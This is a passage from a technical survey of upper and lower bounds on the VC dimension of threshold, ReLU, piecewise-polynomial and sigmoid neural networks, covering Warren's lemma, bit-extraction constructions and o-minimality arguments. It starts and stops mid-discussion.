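The finished network has at most $17k^2$ connections, and only $8k^2$ of their weights depend on the labeling, so we can freeze the others. With $k = 512$, the network then has 2,097,152 adjustable weights and shatters 2,359,296 points. As $k$ grows, the number of points per adjustable weight grows like $\log_2 k$. If we count every connection and threshold as adjustable, the points first outnumber the parameters at $k = 131{,}072$, when the network has about 275 billion parameters.

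The weights that matter are whole numbers between 1 and $k$, so the construction, unlike the sine classifier, doesn't depend on unlimited precision. Each of these weights has $\log_2 k$ bits, and the labels take up one eighth of their combined bits. In a larger network, a weight can usefully hold more bits because there are more units to compare it with.

### Depth, type of input and the final rate

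Maass's theorem applies to any fully connected network with at least two hidden layers that is wide enough to contain this construction. A network with $n$ inputs and $\Theta(n)$ units in total is wide enough if it has $\Theta(n)$ units in the first hidden layer and at least $4\log_2 n$ in the second. Its VC dimension is then of order $n^2\log n$, which is $\Theta(W\log W)$, even when all inputs are 0 or 1.

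Akito Sakurai showed that one hidden layer is enough if the inputs can be real numbers. His results also narrow the constants. *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks* summarises the bounds for large threshold networks as roughly $\tfrac12 W\log_2 U$ (lower) and $W\log_2 U$ (upper). For the network with 300 hidden units, these are about 1 million and 1.9 million. Because the formulas are limiting ones, they indicate the likely size of the VC dimension at this scale but don't guarantee it. For threshold circuits of depth four with $n$ inputs and $U$ units, *On the VC-Dimension of Depth Four Threshold Circuits* (Sakurai, 1993) gives an upper bound of about $(U^2/3+nU)\log U$ and a lower bound of about $\tfrac12(U^2/4+nU)\log U$, which differ by a factor of less than three.

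The table gives the largest VC dimension that a network with $W$ parameters can have. A network with one hidden layer counts as having two layers.

| Layers of units | Real inputs | Inputs of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $W$ | $W$ |
| 2 | $\Theta(W\log W)$ | at least $3W/5$, at most $O(W\log W)$ |
| 3 or more | $\Theta(W\log W)$ | $\Theta(W\log W)$ |

Maass's survey lists the incomplete entry, one hidden layer with Boolean inputs, as an open problem.

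Not every architecture reaches the maximum. Anthony and Bartlett describe a network with $k_1$ units in its first hidden layer and more than $2^{k_1}$ in its second. The first layer can produce only $2^{k_1}$ different outputs, and $2^{k_1}$ units in the second layer are enough for the network to compute every function of those outputs. Any further units in the second layer increase $W$ but not the VC dimension.

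With that qualification, the rate $\Theta(W\log W)$ is settled, and adding layers beyond the first hidden layer doesn't change it. The upper bound doesn't depend on the number of layers, and extra layers that pass a signal along preserve the lower bound at any fixed depth. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives the same rate for all units whose output is a step function with a fixed number of steps, and finds that depth raises the VC dimension when sloped linear pieces replace the steps.

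## Networks of ReLU and other piecewise polynomial units

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its activation function is piecewise polynomial, which means that the real line can be divided into finitely many intervals on each of which the function equals a single polynomial. The ReLU has two linear pieces, which meet at a breakpoint at 0. The squared ReLU, which is $x^2$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise, has degree 2, and a threshold has degree 0.

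The counting argument for threshold networks doesn't carry over to ReLU networks, because a ReLU has infinitely many possible outputs. Instead, one can fix the inputs and treat the network's output as a function of its weights. Cover's count does this for a single unit, where each input divides the space of weights along a hyperplane. In a ReLU network the boundaries can be curved, but they still lie on the zero sets of polynomials.

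Bartlett and colleagues' paper on piecewise linear networks uses a toy example with one input $x$, two hidden ReLUs with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and an output unit that sums their outputs with weights $w_3$ and $w_4$. When $x = 1$ and both $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive, the output is $w_3w_1 + w_4w_2$, a polynomial of degree 2 in the four weights. If only $w_1$ is positive, the output is $w_3w_1$; if only $w_2$ is positive, it is $w_4w_2$; and if neither is, it is 0. The weight space therefore divides into four regions, and the output is a single polynomial in each. The network's label is 1 where the output is positive and 0 elsewhere, so we can count labelings by counting the combinations of signs that a collection of polynomials can take as the weights vary.

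### Warren's lemma

Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*, proved the bound on which nearly all of this work rests. Take $m$ polynomials of degree at most $q$ in $n$ variables, with $m \ge n$ and $q \ge 1$. As the variables range over all real numbers, the number of different patterns of plus and minus signs among the polynomials is at most

$$\left(\frac{4eqm}{n}\right)^{n}.$$

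In one variable, a polynomial of degree $q$ has at most $q$ zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so $m$ such polynomials have at most $qm$ zeros in total. These zeros divide the line into at most $qm+1$ intervals, and no polynomial changes sign inside an interval. With more variables, the zeros form surfaces instead of points, and bounding the number of regions between them requires some topology.

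Most of the $2^m$ conceivable sign patterns never occur. A thousand quadratic polynomials in ten variables have at most about $2\times10^{33}$ sign patterns, compared with $10^{301}$ conceivable ones. The number of variables is the exponent in this bound, while the degree appears only in the base, so even a very high degree has a limited effect on the bound's logarithm.

### Goldberg and Jerrum's theorems

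Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, turned the lemma into a general tool for any class with $W$ real parameters. Suppose that a true-or-false formula decides the label of every input, and that it combines $s$ different polynomial equations or inequalities of degree at most $q$. Then

$$d \;\le\; 2W\log_2(8eqs).$$

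For the proof, take $m$ inputs that the class shatters and put their values into the formula. This leaves $ms$ polynomials in the $W$ parameters, and the labels depend only on their signs. A version of Warren's lemma that counts zero as a third sign, with 8 in place of 4, limits the number of labelings to $(8eqms/W)^W$. Shattering requires $2^m$ of them, so

$$m \;\le\; W\log_2(8eqs) + W\log_2(m/W).$$

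If $m$ exceeded $2W\log_2(8eqs)$, the last term would have to be more than half of $m$. This requires $m/W$ to be below 4, but $m/W$ would also have to be above $8eqs$, which is at least 21.

For example, a union of ten discs in the plane has $W = 30$ parameters, because each disc has two for its centre and one for its radius. A point belongs to the union if it satisfies at least one of $s = 10$ polynomial inequalities of degree $q = 2$. These values give a VC dimension of at most 525 for the class of all such unions. Goldberg and Jerrum gave a lower bound of 30, the number of parameters, and did not know which bound is closer to the true value.

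Their other theorem is for classes that come with a program instead of a formula. The program receives the parameters and an input, and works out the label in at most $t$ steps. Each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers, or compares a number with zero and branches on the result. Any such class satisfies

$$d = O(Wt).$$

Each arithmetic step at most doubles the degree of the expressions in the program, so no degree exceeds $2^t$. The branches contain at most $2^t$ different comparisons in total. Putting both numbers into the theorem for formulas gives an upper bound of $2W(2t+\log_2 8e)$ on the VC dimension.

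A ReLU network is such a program. It performs one multiplication and one addition for most of its weights and one comparison for every unit, so $t$ is proportional to $W$, and the VC dimension is $O(W^2)$. This proved that piecewise polynomial networks of any depth have a VC dimension at most polynomial in their size. For the network with 784 inputs, 300 hidden units and one output unit, $t$ is about 471,000, and the bound is 445 billion, or nearly 1.9 million per weight.

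For programs in general, the rate can't be improved. Goldberg and Jerrum constructed programs whose classes have VC dimension of order $Wt$, and they interpret the result as saying that the information one can extract from a real number is proportional to the time spent on it. The theorem fails if the program can round a number down to a whole number or take its sine in one step. It doesn't cover programs that use the exponential function, so it excludes networks with logistic sigmoid units. It covers a function of similar shape that uses division instead of the exponential, equal to $1-1/(2x+2)$ for $x \ge 0$ and to $1/(2-2x)$ for $x \le 0$.

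Running time is a crude measure, because adding up a thousand numbers takes about a thousand steps but doesn't raise the degree. Bartlett, Indyk and Wagner refined the theorem in 2022. If the program's expressions have degree at most $\Delta$ and the program compares at most $\Lambda$ different expressions with zero, the pseudodimension is $O(W\log(\Delta\Lambda))$. This refinement is now a standard tool outside the study of neural networks. *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates* (2026) and *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) both use it to study how to choose the settings of learning algorithms from data.

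The same reduction is possible for networks. Once we know which of the earlier ReLUs are on (have a positive net input) and which are off, the net input of the next one is a single polynomial. Bartlett and colleagues use this to show that fewer than $2\times 3^U$ polynomial inequalities, of degree at most $U+1$, determine the label. The theorem for formulas then gives $d = O(WU)$. For the network with 300 hidden units, this comes to 231 million, about two thousand times less than 445 billion.

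### Cutting up the space of weights layer by layer

Even the improved count is higher than necessary, because it includes every polynomial throughout the space of weights, even where its sign doesn't affect the output. In the toy network, the sign of $w_3w_1+w_4w_2$ is irrelevant wherever one of the two hidden units is off. *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov, 1998) avoids this overcounting by dividing the space of weights into regions one layer at a time. Bartlett and colleagues later sharpened the argument.

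Let $k_i$ be the number of units in layer $i$, and let $W_i$ be the number of parameters in layers 1 to $i$ taken together. Fix $m$ inputs to the network. The net input of a first-layer unit on any one of them is a linear function of the weights, which makes $mk_1$ linear functions of $W_1$ variables. By a slightly stronger form of Warren's lemma, they have at most

$$2\left(\frac{2emk_1}{W_1}\right)^{W_1}$$

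sign patterns. Cut the space of weights into regions according to these patterns. Within a region, each first-layer unit stays on or stays off for each of the $m$ inputs, however the weights move.

Inside one region, then, the outputs of the first layer are either 0 or linear in the weights. The second layer multiplies them by weights of its own, so its net inputs are polynomials of degree 2 in $W_2$ variables. Apply the lemma again and cut the region into smaller ones, in which the units of the second layer also stay on or off. Each further layer multiplies by one more weight and raises the degree by one. After the last hidden layer, the network's output on each input is a single polynomial of degree at most $L$ in every region, and a final use of the lemma counts its signs. Multiplying the counts for all layers gives

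$$G(m) \;\le\; \prod_{i=1}^{L} 2\left(\frac{2em\,i\,k_i}{W_i}\right)^{W_i}.$$

Comparing this with $2^m$ and solving for $m$ gives a bound on the VC dimension for any ReLU network with more than two units:

$$d \;\le\; L + \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L} W_i\Big)\log_2\!\big(4eR\log_2(2eR)\big), \qquad R = \sum_{i=1}^{L} i\,k_i.$$

The sum of the $W_i$ is at most $WL$, and the logarithm is of order $\log W$, so $d = O(WL\log W)$.

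The 1998 bound had an additional term of order $WL^2$ because its proof allowed the degree to double at every layer. For units with linear pieces this is far too loose, since it allows a degree of 524,288 at layer 20, where the true degree is at most 20.

### Effective depth

The sum of the $W_i$ does not treat all parameters alike. A parameter in the first layer belongs to $W_1$, to $W_2$ and to every later $W_i$, so the sum includes it $L$ times. A parameter in the last layer belongs only to $W_L$ and enters once. Bartlett and colleagues define the effective depth as

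$$\bar L = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{L}W_i,$$

which lies between 1 and $L$, and their bound is really $O(\bar L W\log U)$. If a ten-layer network has the same number of parameters in every layer, its effective depth is 5.5. With nearly all of them in the first layer it is close to 10, and with nearly all in the last it is close to 1.

This is because a change in an early weight passes through all the later layers and can switch units on or off in each of them, whereas a change in a weight of the output unit only rescales one term of the final sum. In threshold networks, once a region fixes a unit's outputs at 0 or 1, small changes in the unit's weights no longer affect the next layer. Each parameter then counts once, whatever its layer, and the same proof gives the bound of order $W\log U$ for these networks.

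### The bound for the network with 300 hidden units

The hidden layer of this network has 235,500 parameters and the output unit has 301, so $W_1 = 235{,}500$, $W_2 = 235{,}801$ and their sum is 471,301. The effective depth is 1.999, because almost all the parameters belong to the first layer. With 300 units in the first layer and one in the second, $R = 300 + 2 = 302$, and

$$d \;\le\; 2 + 471{,}301\times\log_2\!\big(1208e\,\log_2(604e)\big) \approx 7.1\text{ million}.$$

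The bound of 7.1 million is 30 per parameter, compared with about 19 for threshold units wired the same way. At nearly three examples per unit of VC dimension, the VC inequality would need about 19 million training examples to give a nontrivial bound. The 7.1 million is partly a result of using a closed form for convenience. Setting the product for $G(m)$ equal to $2^m$ and solving numerically gives about 5.5 million.

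Counting the settings of 32-bit weights gave an upper bound of 7.5 million for any activation function. The bound based on the geometry of ReLU networks is only 6% lower, or 28% lower when solved numerically. For 16-bit weights, counting gives 3.8 million, which is lower than both ReLU bounds.

### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

The factor $L$ in the upper bound reflects a real ability of deep networks to store many labels in the binary digits of one weight and read them out over successive layers. This is possible because a ReLU can pass on a real number. The technique is called bit extraction. Goldberg and Jerrum used it for programs, and Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov later adapted it to networks with any number of layers.

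Suppose there are six inputs, each of which specifies a row (1 or 2) and a position (1, 2 or 3). As in Maass's construction for threshold networks, each value arrives as a block of 0s with a single 1 that marks it. Let the desired labels be 1, 0, 1 in the first row and 0, 1, 1 in the second. Read as binary fractions, these are $0.101 = 0.625$ and $0.011 = 0.375$. The first unit of the network has these two numbers as its weights on the row block, so it outputs 0.625 for any input in row 1. The following layers recover the digits by checking whether the number is at least one half, then doubling it and subtracting the digit just found:

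| Step | Number | At least ½? | Digit | Twice the number, minus the digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | yes | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | no | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | yes | 1 | 0 |

To select the right digit, the network adds each digit to the matching entry of the position block, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the sum over the three positions is the desired label. Changing only the two stored weights produces all 64 labelings of the six inputs.

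With $n$ stored weights of $M$ digits each, the network shatters $nM$ points. In the version by Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov, it has $2M$ layers and $10M+n-7$ parameters. With $M = 100$ and $n = 100{,}000$, about 101,000 parameters in 200 layers shatter ten million points, or 99 points per parameter. In general, this construction gives a VC dimension of order $WL$. It doesn't work with threshold units, because they output only 0 or 1 and so cannot pass the remaining digits to the next layer.

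### Reading several digits at a time

Reading one binary digit at a time uses up layers quickly and leaves most of the parameters only storing numbers. Bartlett and colleagues gained a further logarithmic factor by reading $r$ digits at once. The first $r$ binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 determine which of $2^r$ equal intervals it lies in. A small group of ReLUs can test for each interval, and all the groups work in parallel. For $r = 2$, the number 0.625 lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so its first two binary digits are 1 and 0. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 2 leaves 0.5, which contains the remaining digits.

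Each such step takes five layers, however large $r$ is, but the number of parameters grows slightly faster than $2^r$. The table applies their formulas to networks with one million parameters and 103 layers, enough for 20 steps.

| Digits per step | Digits per stored weight | Parameters used for reading | Points shattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 642 | 20 million |
| 4 | 80 | 5,322 | 80 million |
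| 8 | 160 | 98,282 | 144 million |
| 10 | 200 | 431,322 | 114 million |

At first, larger steps cost next to nothing. Beyond eight digits, the machinery for reading takes up so many parameters that too few remain for storage. The best $r$ grows like $\log(W/L)$, so each stored weight can hold order $L\log(W/L)$ digits, and the VC dimension is

$$\Omega\big(WL\log(W/L)\big).$$

Sakurai had already announced a lower bound of the same form in 1998, with the number of hidden units inside the logarithm instead of the number of weights. The upper and lower bounds grow at nearly the same rate, but their constant factors differ. For the network in the table that reads eight digits at a time, the upper bound is about 2.8 billion, roughly nineteen times the 144 million points that the network shatters.

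This construction needs very precise weights. In the best case, the stored numbers have 160 binary digits, and the units that test for intervals need weights as large as $2^{162}$. Real computers store weights with limited precision, which limits how far the VC dimension can grow with depth. If each of the million weights has 32 bits, the VC dimension cannot exceed 32 million, whatever the depth.

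Bit extraction cannot yield a better rate for ReLU networks. To read the last digit of a number with $M$ binary digits, a network's output has to switch between 0 and 1 each time the number goes up by one unit in that digit, so it must switch $2^M-1$ times. The output of a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of this number, and each layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most a factor proportional to the number of connections entering the layer. Bartlett and colleagues deduce that $M$ is at most $L\log_2(26W/L)$, or about 1,850 digits for a million parameters and 103 layers. At most $W$ weights can store digits, so the total number of digits the network can extract is at most of order $WL\log(W/L)$.

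### Some networks of each size, not all of them

The upper bound $O(WL\log W)$ applies to every ReLU network with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers, but the lower bound applies only to the best-designed ones. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, whenever $L$ is large enough and $W$ is larger than a constant times $L$, some network with at most $W$ parameters and $L$ layers has a VC dimension of order $WL\log(W/L)$. Such a network has to have most of its parameters near the input, where the stored numbers are.

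Other networks of the same size can have a much smaller VC dimension. For example, suppose a network has one input and 100 layers, with a single unit in each of the first 98 layers, 300,000 units in the next and one in the last. It has 900,197 parameters, but nearly all of them are in the last two layers, so its effective depth is only 1.7. Its VC dimension is therefore $O(W\log U)$ with a small constant, as if it had only two layers. For a given architecture, a figure of order $WL\log W$ is an upper bound, and the lower bound doesn't imply that the architecture comes close to it.

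Consider the largest VC dimension among networks with $W$ weights and $L$ layers. The two bounds together determine its growth rate whenever $L$ is noticeably smaller than $W$, for example below $W^{0.99}$. Then $\log(W/L)$ and $\log W$ differ only by a constant factor, so the rate is $\Theta(WL\log W)$. When $L$ is proportional to $W$, Goldberg and Jerrum's general bound of order $W^2$ matches the lower bound. Koiran and Sontag had earlier built networks with VC dimension of order $W^2$, also with very many layers. The rate remains open only in the narrow range between these cases, where the bounds differ by at most a logarithmic factor.

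The upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor when they are stated in terms of units instead of layers. A network that reads one digit at a time uses order $M$ units and order $M+n$ parameters, and it shatters $nM$ points. When $n$ is at least $M$, this is order $WU$, the same as the upper bound from counting polynomial inequalities. So the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with $W$ parameters and $U$ units is $\Theta(WU)$. The upper bound in terms of units is more useful than the one in terms of layers for very narrow, deep networks, where $U$ is close to $L$ and it avoids the logarithmic factor. For the network with 300 hidden units in one layer, the bound in terms of units was 231 million, while the bound in terms of layers was 7.1 million.

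### How depth matters for different activation functions

The layer-by-layer proof also works for activation functions with curved pieces, but the degrees grow faster. If the pieces have degree $q$, the net inputs at layer $i$ can have degree $1+(i-1)q^{i-1}$ in the weights. At layer 10, this is 4,609 for squared ReLUs, compared with 10 for ordinary ReLUs. The logarithm of the degree is proportional to the depth, so the bound again includes the term of order $WL^2$.

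| Activation function | Lower bound, for some networks | Upper bound, for all networks |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant | $W\log W$ | $W\log W$ |
| Piecewise linear | $WL\log(W/L)$ | $WL\log W$ |
| Piecewise polynomial, degree 2 or more | $WL\log(W/L)$ | $WL\log W + WL^2$ |

For a given number of weights $W$, the growth rate of the VC dimension does not depend on depth for piecewise constant units, increases linearly with depth for piecewise linear units, and increases at most quadratically for piecewise polynomial units. With a fixed number of layers, the rate is $\Theta(W\log W)$ in all three cases, as Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov had noted. The exceptions are networks with a single layer and networks of threshold units with one hidden layer and Boolean inputs, for which the question is open.

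Nobody knows whether curved pieces allow the VC dimension to grow quadratically with depth. The gap between the upper and lower bounds opens only once $L$ exceeds $\log W$, which is about 30 layers for a billion parameters. With 100 layers and a billion parameters, the two expressions in the last row differ by a factor of about six, ignoring their constants. Bartlett and colleagues write that closing the gap will take a technique other than bit extraction. Their count of pieces supports this claim less firmly for curved units than for ReLUs, because with degree 2 or more it still allows order $L^2$ digits in each weight. When $U$ is smaller than $L^2$, their upper bound of $O(WU)$ narrows the gap.

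If the activation function is a single polynomial with no breakpoints, the VC dimension is known up to a constant factor. The output is then a polynomial in the weights over the entire weight space, so there are no regions to count, and Sakurai shows that the VC dimension is $\Theta(WL\log q)$. The quadratic term in the upper bound for piecewise polynomial units therefore comes from combining breakpoints with high degrees.

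Vidyasagar and Rojas (2018), in *An Improved Bound on the VC-Dimension of Neural Networks with Polynomial Activation*, tried to lower the constant for such networks. Warren's lemma uses only the highest total degree, but a network's output usually has a high degree in the early weights and a low degree in the late weights. Their bound accounts for this difference and is lowest when each layer's share of the parameters differs most from its share of the total degree. They report a reduction of 12.5% for an example with 70 parameters, but their calculation swaps the two layers' degrees. With the correct degrees, the reduction is about 0.1%, because each layer's share of the parameters nearly equals its share of the total degree.

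### Extensions since 2024

Recent work has mostly extended the method to new classes, partly to cover networks that solve differential equations. Training such a network means making an expression involving its first and second derivatives small at sampled points, so a guarantee for other points needs the VC dimension of the derivatives. *Expressive Power of Deep Networks on Manifolds* (2025) rewrites the derivatives of networks with powers of ReLUs as larger networks of the same kind, then partitions the weight space as before. *On the Dimension-Free Approximation of Deep Neural Networks for Symmetric Korobov Functions* (2025) follows the first derivatives of squared-ReLU networks through the layers directly and obtains polynomials in the weights of degree at most $1+L2^L$.

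Tepakbong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *$H^2(\Omega)$ A Priori Error Bounds for Boundary-Adapted PINNs…*, extend this to second derivatives of squared-ReLU networks whose output passes through a fixed smooth function that enforces the boundary conditions. The VC dimension of these derivatives is $O(WL(L+\log k))$, where $k$ is the number of units in the widest layer. The bound for the networks themselves has the same form, including the term quadratic in $L$, so taking derivatives increases the bound by at most a constant factor.

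Basu and Parida (2024) generalise the count of sign patterns to polynomials restricted to a curved surface, itself defined by polynomial equations. Their bound depends on the dimension and degree of the surface, not on the dimension of the surrounding space. This is useful for networks whose weights must satisfy equations, because these networks have fewer degrees of freedom than weights. *Erzeugunsgrad, VC-Dimension and Neural Networks with rational activation function* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for units that compute ratios of polynomials, where the dimension of the space of allowed parameters controls the VC dimension up to logarithmic terms.

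The bit-extraction constructions above use inputs that make the digits easy to find. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) extends the technique by storing an identifying number for each input alongside its label. The network reads off groups of digits until the identifier matches the input, then outputs that label. Larger groups need more width but fewer layers, much as in the table above.

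The upper bounds also limit what small networks can approximate, though the remaining gap in the bounds weakens these limits. If a network architecture can closely approximate every smooth function with a small bump, upward or downward, at each point of a fine grid in the input space, it can produce every pattern of signs on the grid. It therefore shatters the grid, so its VC dimension is at least the number of grid points. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, by Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), uses this argument for networks whose units apply a power of the ReLU. For functions of ten variables with bounded derivatives up to order two, the bound $O(W^2)$ shows that accuracy $\varepsilon$ requires at least order $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ parameters. If the depth grows no faster than a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the bound with $WL^2$ raises this to order $\varepsilon^{-5}$, up to logarithms. The paper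 extends both results to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which have adjustable curves on their connections instead of fixed activation functions, by rewriting each one as a larger network of ReLU powers.

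## Networks of sigmoid units

The logistic sigmoid, $\sigma(y)=1/(1+e^{-y})$, is a smooth version of the threshold function, rising from 0 to 1. Gradient descent can't train threshold units because their slope is zero almost everywhere, so early work on training multi-layer networks mostly used the sigmoid and similar functions. In this section, the hidden units apply such a function and the output unit applies a threshold to produce a label.

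The counting argument for threshold networks fails for sigmoid networks because a sigmoid unit has infinitely many possible outputs, and the argument for ReLU networks fails because the sigmoid is not a polynomial on any interval. It isn't even obvious that the VC dimension is finite, because some networks with only a few parameters and a very smooth activation function can shatter sets of any size.

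### Smooth activation functions with infinite VC dimension

The one-parameter sine classifier, which outputs the sign of $\sin(ax)$, has infinite VC dimension even if its inputs must be whole numbers. Anthony and Bartlett use the inputs $1, 2, 4, \ldots, 2^{m-1}$. They write the desired labels as binary digits, with 0 for $+$ and 1 for $-$, append a final 1, read the result as a binary fraction $c$, and set $a = 2\pi c$. For the labels $+,-,+$ this gives $c = 0.0101$ in binary, or 0.3125. At the inputs 1, 2 and 4, the argument of the sine is 0.3125, 0.625 and 1.25 full turns. The sine is positive in the first half of each turn and negative in the second, so the labels come out as $+,-,+$. Each doubling of the input moves the next digit of $c$ to just after the binary point. This is bit extraction again, but with one sine instead of many layers of ReLUs.

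A sine wave is not a sigmoid, and one might hope that an activation function that only ever increases, and stays between 0 and 1, would be safe. Eduardo Sontag showed in 1992 that it need not be. Maass gives one of Sontag's examples:

$$\Psi(y) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan y + \frac{\cos y}{7(1+y^2)} + \frac12.$$

This function has derivatives of every order and increases strictly from 0 to 1. The cosine term makes its slope vary, but the 7 in the denominator keeps the slope positive. If two hidden units have net inputs $y$ and $-y$, the arctangents cancel when their outputs are added, and subtracting 1 leaves $2\cos y/(7(1+y^2))$, which has the same sign as $\cos y$. Shifting $y$ by $\pi/2$ changes the cosine into a sine, so the network can reproduce the sine classifier and has infinite VC dimension. For networks with $n$ binary inputs, Sontag constructed similar activation functions that let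 two hidden units compute every Boolean function of the inputs.

Anthony and Bartlett have an example that is even harder to tell from the real sigmoid:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}} + c\,y^3e^{-y^2}\sin y.$$

For small positive $c$, $s$ has the sigmoid's shape, curving upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. With $c = 0.05$ it differs from the sigmoid by less than 0.02 everywhere, and by about $10^{-42}$ at $y = 10$. Yet a network with one input, two such hidden units and five parameters has infinite VC dimension, by the same cancellation. Replacing $s$ with a staircase of many small steps makes the VC dimension finite. Anthony and Bartlett think it unnatural that such a small change should affect how networks behave in applications. The shattering also relies on weights of unlimited precision. With five 32-bit weights, the VC dimension is at most 160.

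### Excluding endless oscillation

All these examples contain a hidden, endless oscillation. The equation $\Psi(y)+\Psi(-y)=1$ has infinitely many separate solutions, one at each zero of the cosine. For the standard sigmoid, $\sigma(y)+\sigma(-y)=1$ holds for every $y$, so the solutions form a single interval.

Mathematical logic has a condition, called o-minimality, that excludes such oscillation. The definable sets are those that one can build, using "and", "or", "not" and "there exists", from the sets described by polynomial equations and inequalities and the graph of some further function, such as the exponential. A function is definable if its graph is. The definable sets form an o-minimal structure if every definable subset of the real line consists of finitely many points and intervals. The sine function can't belong to any such structure, because its zeros are infinitely many separate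 points, and neither can $\Psi$. A. J. Wilkie proved in the 1990s that the structure built from arithmetic and the exponential function is o-minimal.

Although the condition is only about subsets of a line, it implies that definable sets in every dimension have finitely many connected pieces. If one formula with parameters defines a family of sets, a single number $K$ also bounds the number of pieces in every set of the family. For a network with one input, the inputs labelled $+$ therefore form at most $K$ points and intervals, whatever the weights. The network can't label $2K+1$ points alternately, starting and ending with $+$, because that would take $K+1$ pieces, so its VC dimension is at most $2K$. The proof is longer for more inputs, but M. C. Laskowski had shown in 1992 that every definable family in an o-minimal structure has finite VC dimension.

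Angus Macintyre and Sontag used this approach in 1993 to prove that sigmoid networks with arbitrary real inputs and weights have finite VC dimension. Their theorem covers every feedforward network whose activation functions are definable from arithmetic and the exponential. The proof gives no useful estimate of $K$, so it left open whether the VC dimension grows moderately or astronomically with network size.

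### Finiteness for modern networks

Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity*, extended this kind of result to the components of current networks. They prove that for each architecture there is a finite constant $K$ such that order

$$\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples are enough to keep training and test error within $\varepsilon$ of each other for all settings of the weights at once. A similar statement holds for real-valued outputs when the loss is bounded and definable.

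The architecture has to be fixed, including its width, depth and the length of any input sequence, but the weights can be arbitrarily large. Every operation must be definable in the same o-minimal structure, as a function of its inputs and weights together. On a bounded interval, $\sin(ax)$ is definable for any fixed $a$, but if $a$ is a weight that can grow without limit, the function can oscillate arbitrarily many times on that interval and is not definable in $x$ and $a$ together. Kratsios and colleagues therefore allow sines, which many language models use to encode word positions, only on bounded ranges and with fixed or bounded frequencies.

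They cover activation functions including ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softplus, ELU, Swish, SwiGLU and the common approximation to GELU, as well as the other standard operations, such as convolution, attention and normalisation. The logical principle is the one from the 1990s, and most of the new work is checking these components one by one.

The theorem doesn't calculate $K$, so it can't distinguish an architecture that needs a thousand examples from one that needs $10^{20}$. It also doesn't show how $K$ grows with network size or whether training will find good weights. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse a property for comparing architectures. They hope to get numbers from a newer version of o-minimality, which assigns each definable set a degree and a format that limit its number of pieces.

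### Counting solutions of equations with exponentials

Karpinski and Macintyre (1997) proved in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks* that the VC dimension of a sigmoid network is at most polynomial in the network's size. In place of the earlier argument from logic, they used a theorem by Askold Khovanskii that bounds the number of solutions to certain systems of equations.

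Khovanskii's theorem applies to Pfaffian functions. A list of functions $f_1,\ldots,f_q$ is a Pfaffian chain if every derivative of each $f_i$ is a polynomial in the variables and $f_1,\ldots,f_i$. A Pfaffian function is a polynomial in the variables and the members of such a chain. The exponential forms a chain of length one because it is its own derivative. The sigmoid also forms a chain of length one, since $\sigma' = \sigma-\sigma^2$. The arctangent needs a chain of length two, because its derivative, $1/(1+y^2)$, must come first. Sine and cosine don't form a chain in either order, because the derivative of each involves the other.

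In the simplest case there are $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns. Each is a polynomial, of degree $d_i$, in the unknowns and in $q$ exponentials of linear functions of the unknowns. The number of nondegenerate solutions is then at most

$$2^{q(q-1)/2}\; d_1d_2\cdots d_n\,(d_1+\cdots+d_n+1)^q.$$

The equation $ay+be^y+c=0$, for example, has $n=q=d_1=1$, so the bound is 2. This is exact, because a straight line can cross an exponential curve twice but no more. The bound doesn't depend on the sizes of the coefficients, so it can work for unlimited weights. If there are fewer equations than unknowns, the solutions form curves or surfaces, and a similar formula with the same factor $2^{q(q-1)/2}$ bounds the number of connected components.

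### From components to the VC dimension

The first part of Karpinski and Macintyre's proof generalises the counting of sign patterns of polynomials. Suppose a network with $W$ weights shatters $m$ inputs. Each input again divides the weight space along the surface where the network's output is zero, so there should be at least one region for each of the $2^m$ labellings.

There is a complication: surfaces can touch without crossing, and a labeling may occur only at a single point where several of them meet. Karpinski and Macintyre therefore shift the surfaces slightly. By Sard's theorem, a standard result of differential topology, almost every small shift removes the irregular contacts, and they choose one that gives every labeling a region of its own. Warren's topological argument then limits the number of regions by the total number of connected components in all intersections of the surfaces.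 If no intersection has more than $B$ components, the result is

$$2^m \le B\left(\frac{2em}{W}\right)^W, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad d \le 2\log_2 B + 16W.$$

For a single linear unit, the surfaces are hyperplanes and any intersection of them is connected, so $B=1$. For polynomials, a theorem by John Milnor bounds $B$, which gives Goldberg and Jerrum's results again.

What remains is to bound $B$ for a sigmoid network. An intersection of surfaces consists of all weights at which the network has given outputs on several inputs, at most $W$ of them. Khovanskii's formula doesn't apply to this directly, because a network with several layers has exponentials inside other exponentials. Karpinski and Macintyre remove the nesting by treating the net input and the output of every unit as extra unknowns. Take a chain of two sigmoid units whose final output is $w_3\,\sigma(w_2\,\sigma(w_1x))$. The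 condition that this equals $\epsilon$ becomes the system

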